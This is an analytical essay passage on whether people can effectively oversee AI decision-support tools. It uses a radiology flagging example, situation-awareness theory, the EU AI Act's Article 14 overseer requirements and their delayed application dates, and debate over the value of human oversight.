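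Whether this radiologist's tally is a counterexample to the hierarchy depends on how comprehension is defined. Endsley defined it as grasping what the elements of a situation mean, and Jiang and colleagues similarly describe level 2 as seeing the significance of events for one's goals. Someone defending the hierarchy could say that the radiologist has comprehension in this broad sense, because "a flag on calcium is usually false" is a kind of meaning. The hierarchy then holds, but comprehension includes the rule that produces the forecast, so it's hardly surprising that the forecast depends on it. Sanneman and Shah define comprehension more narrowly, as knowing why the system acted. Explainability researchers need this definition, and under it the tally is a counterexample.

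Understanding how a tool works becomes more valuable when conditions change. If the hospital buys a scanner that makes every image brighter, the radiologist's tally will have come from darker images than the new ones. A colleague who knows that the tool reacts to bright patches would expect more false alarms on every kind of scan, but would need a new tally to know how many more. An overseer who uses both kinds of knowledge can anticipate a new weakness and then measure it.

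### Full awareness and a bad decision

Endsley deliberately left decisions out of her model. Jiang and colleagues note that someone with perfect awareness may still decide badly because they were trained incorrectly. Sanneman and Shah likewise say that awareness is necessary but not sufficient for good team performance. However, awareness is not always necessary for relying on AI well. If a tool is better than its user on every kind of case and its errors are random, a user who accepts every recommendation does as well as anyone could.

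Much of what the model omits is self-knowledge, which the National Academies committee added to its own account. A radiologist who correctly projects how well the tool will do on a scan can't tell whether it will do better than they would unless they also know how accurate their own reading is likely to be.

The costs of the two possible mistakes matter too. If missing a bleed does 20 times as much harm as an unnecessary intervention, a radiologist should act on a flag with probability p of being right whenever

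20 × p > 1 × (1 − p),

which is true if p is above 1/21, or about 5%. A radiologist could correctly expect a flag to be false and still be right to act on it. The usual measures of appropriate reliance would record this as over-reliance if the flag turned out to be wrong.

A person may also know enough but lack a reason to use the knowledge, in which case another explanation wouldn't help. The factory inspector who accepts recommendations unchecked does so to save time, not out of confusion about the AI. In the Mars studies, participants who saw the conditions reported more effort and mental demand, which some overseers would rather avoid. Accountability can also discourage people from using what they know. If a hospital requires a written justification for every override but none for an acceptance, radiologists will sometimes leave a flag in place that they believe is false.

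### What Article 14 expects of an overseer

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) explains that oversight is meant in particular for risks that remain after the Act's other requirements, such as those on data, accuracy and cybersecurity, have been applied. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, lists five things overseers must be able to do. It does not mention situation awareness, so the levels assigned to them below are again an interpretation.

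| Ability | What it draws on |
|---|---|
| (a) Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies | Comprehension and perception |
| (b) Remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on it | Knowledge of oneself, outside the three levels |
| (c) Interpret its output correctly | Comprehension |
| (d) Decide not to use it, or override its output | A decision, based partly on projection |
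| (e) Intervene or stop it safely | An action, based on perceiving trouble in time |

The stop button in (e) requires the fewest assumptions about human psychology, but somebody has to notice the problem first, so it depends on the monitoring in (a). Bainbridge pointed out that people monitor badly when anomalies are rare. The evidence that people can interpret output correctly, as (c) requires, is stronger where checking is easy. Factory workers used heatmaps very well, but radiologists with heatmaps became only slightly more selective about the advice they followed.

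Requirement (b) assumes that people can notice their own over-reliance, which is harder than knowing that the tendency exists. The Army aviators' ratings of their own understanding hardly changed when their comprehension fell, and a tutorial that made people's estimates of their own scores more accurate did not significantly improve their reliance. The requirement also mentions only over-reliance, not under-reliance. A radiologist who responded to it by rejecting more flags, both correct and incorrect, would over-rely less but might miss more bleeds.

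Requirement (d) is the most demanding because overseers have to make this decision "in any particular situation". This requires appropriate reliance in each case, which people in the experiments seldom achieved. Deciding not to use the system at all is even harder because overseers must make a forecast before they have any output to inspect, and the delegation experiments give little reason to think that people forecast well.

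For remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, the Act generally requires two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. If each accepted 40% of wrong matches and their mistakes were independent, both would accept only 16%. But two people looking at the same convincing match will probably make many of the same mistakes, so the figure would be between 16% and 40%. EU or national law can waive the second check in policing, migration, border control and asylum if lawmakers consider it disproportionate.

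Article 14 requires the provider to supply the system in a form that enables people to do all this "as appropriate and proportionate". A provider might therefore supply a manual, a warning about automation bias and a stop button without anyone measuring whether overseers catch errors. Technical standards could ask for such measurements. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the standards bodies had missed two deadlines and published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management.

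These delays are one reason the requirements do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the start to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, which would probably include the head-scan tool. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) says these dates are fixed, whether or not the standards are ready. In general, systems already on the market by then fall under the rules only if their design later changes significantly. A hospital could therefore keep using an older tool that Article 14 does not cover.

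### The case against oversight policies and the case for keeping them

Ben Green argued in 2022 that people cannot provide the oversight that policies on government algorithms require of them. He said these policies also create a false sense of security, which makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms and for the people responsible to avoid blame. He proposed that institutions justify an algorithm before using it, with evidence that any planned oversight works, and submit that justification to democratic review.

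The evidence on requirement (d) supports the first part of his argument, but it doesn't show that people are useless as overseers. Gaube and colleagues accept that oversight fails easily, can introduce new errors and can create an illusion of control when people have responsibility without the power to prevent harm. They still regard human oversight as a critical and perhaps final safeguard. Overseers can also judge whether an output is fair, which an accuracy test may not measure.

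Whether an imperfect overseer helps depends on how many of the tool's mistakes they correct and how many correct outputs they wrongly override. Suppose a tool is wrong on 5 scans in 100 and the overseer corrects half of those mistakes. If the overseer also wrongly overrides 2% of the correct outputs, total errors fall from 5 to about 4.4. At 3%, they rise to about 5.4, and if all errors are equally harmful, patients would be better off without the overseer. A policy that warns only about over-reliance could push an overseer's rate of wrongful overrides from 2% to 3%.

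Some oversight does not require judging single cases. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight from two other kinds. In systemic oversight, people examine results collected over days or weeks and then retrain or redesign the system. In compliance oversight, they enforce rules and contracts. A safety officer who compares a month of flags with confirmed diagnoses can discover the calcium problem without being able to say whether the next flag is right. This kind of review is closer to what Green wants from institutions, and it relies more on record-keeping than on vigilance. But a monthly audit comes too late for the current patient, so somebody still has to decide what to do about that patient's flag.
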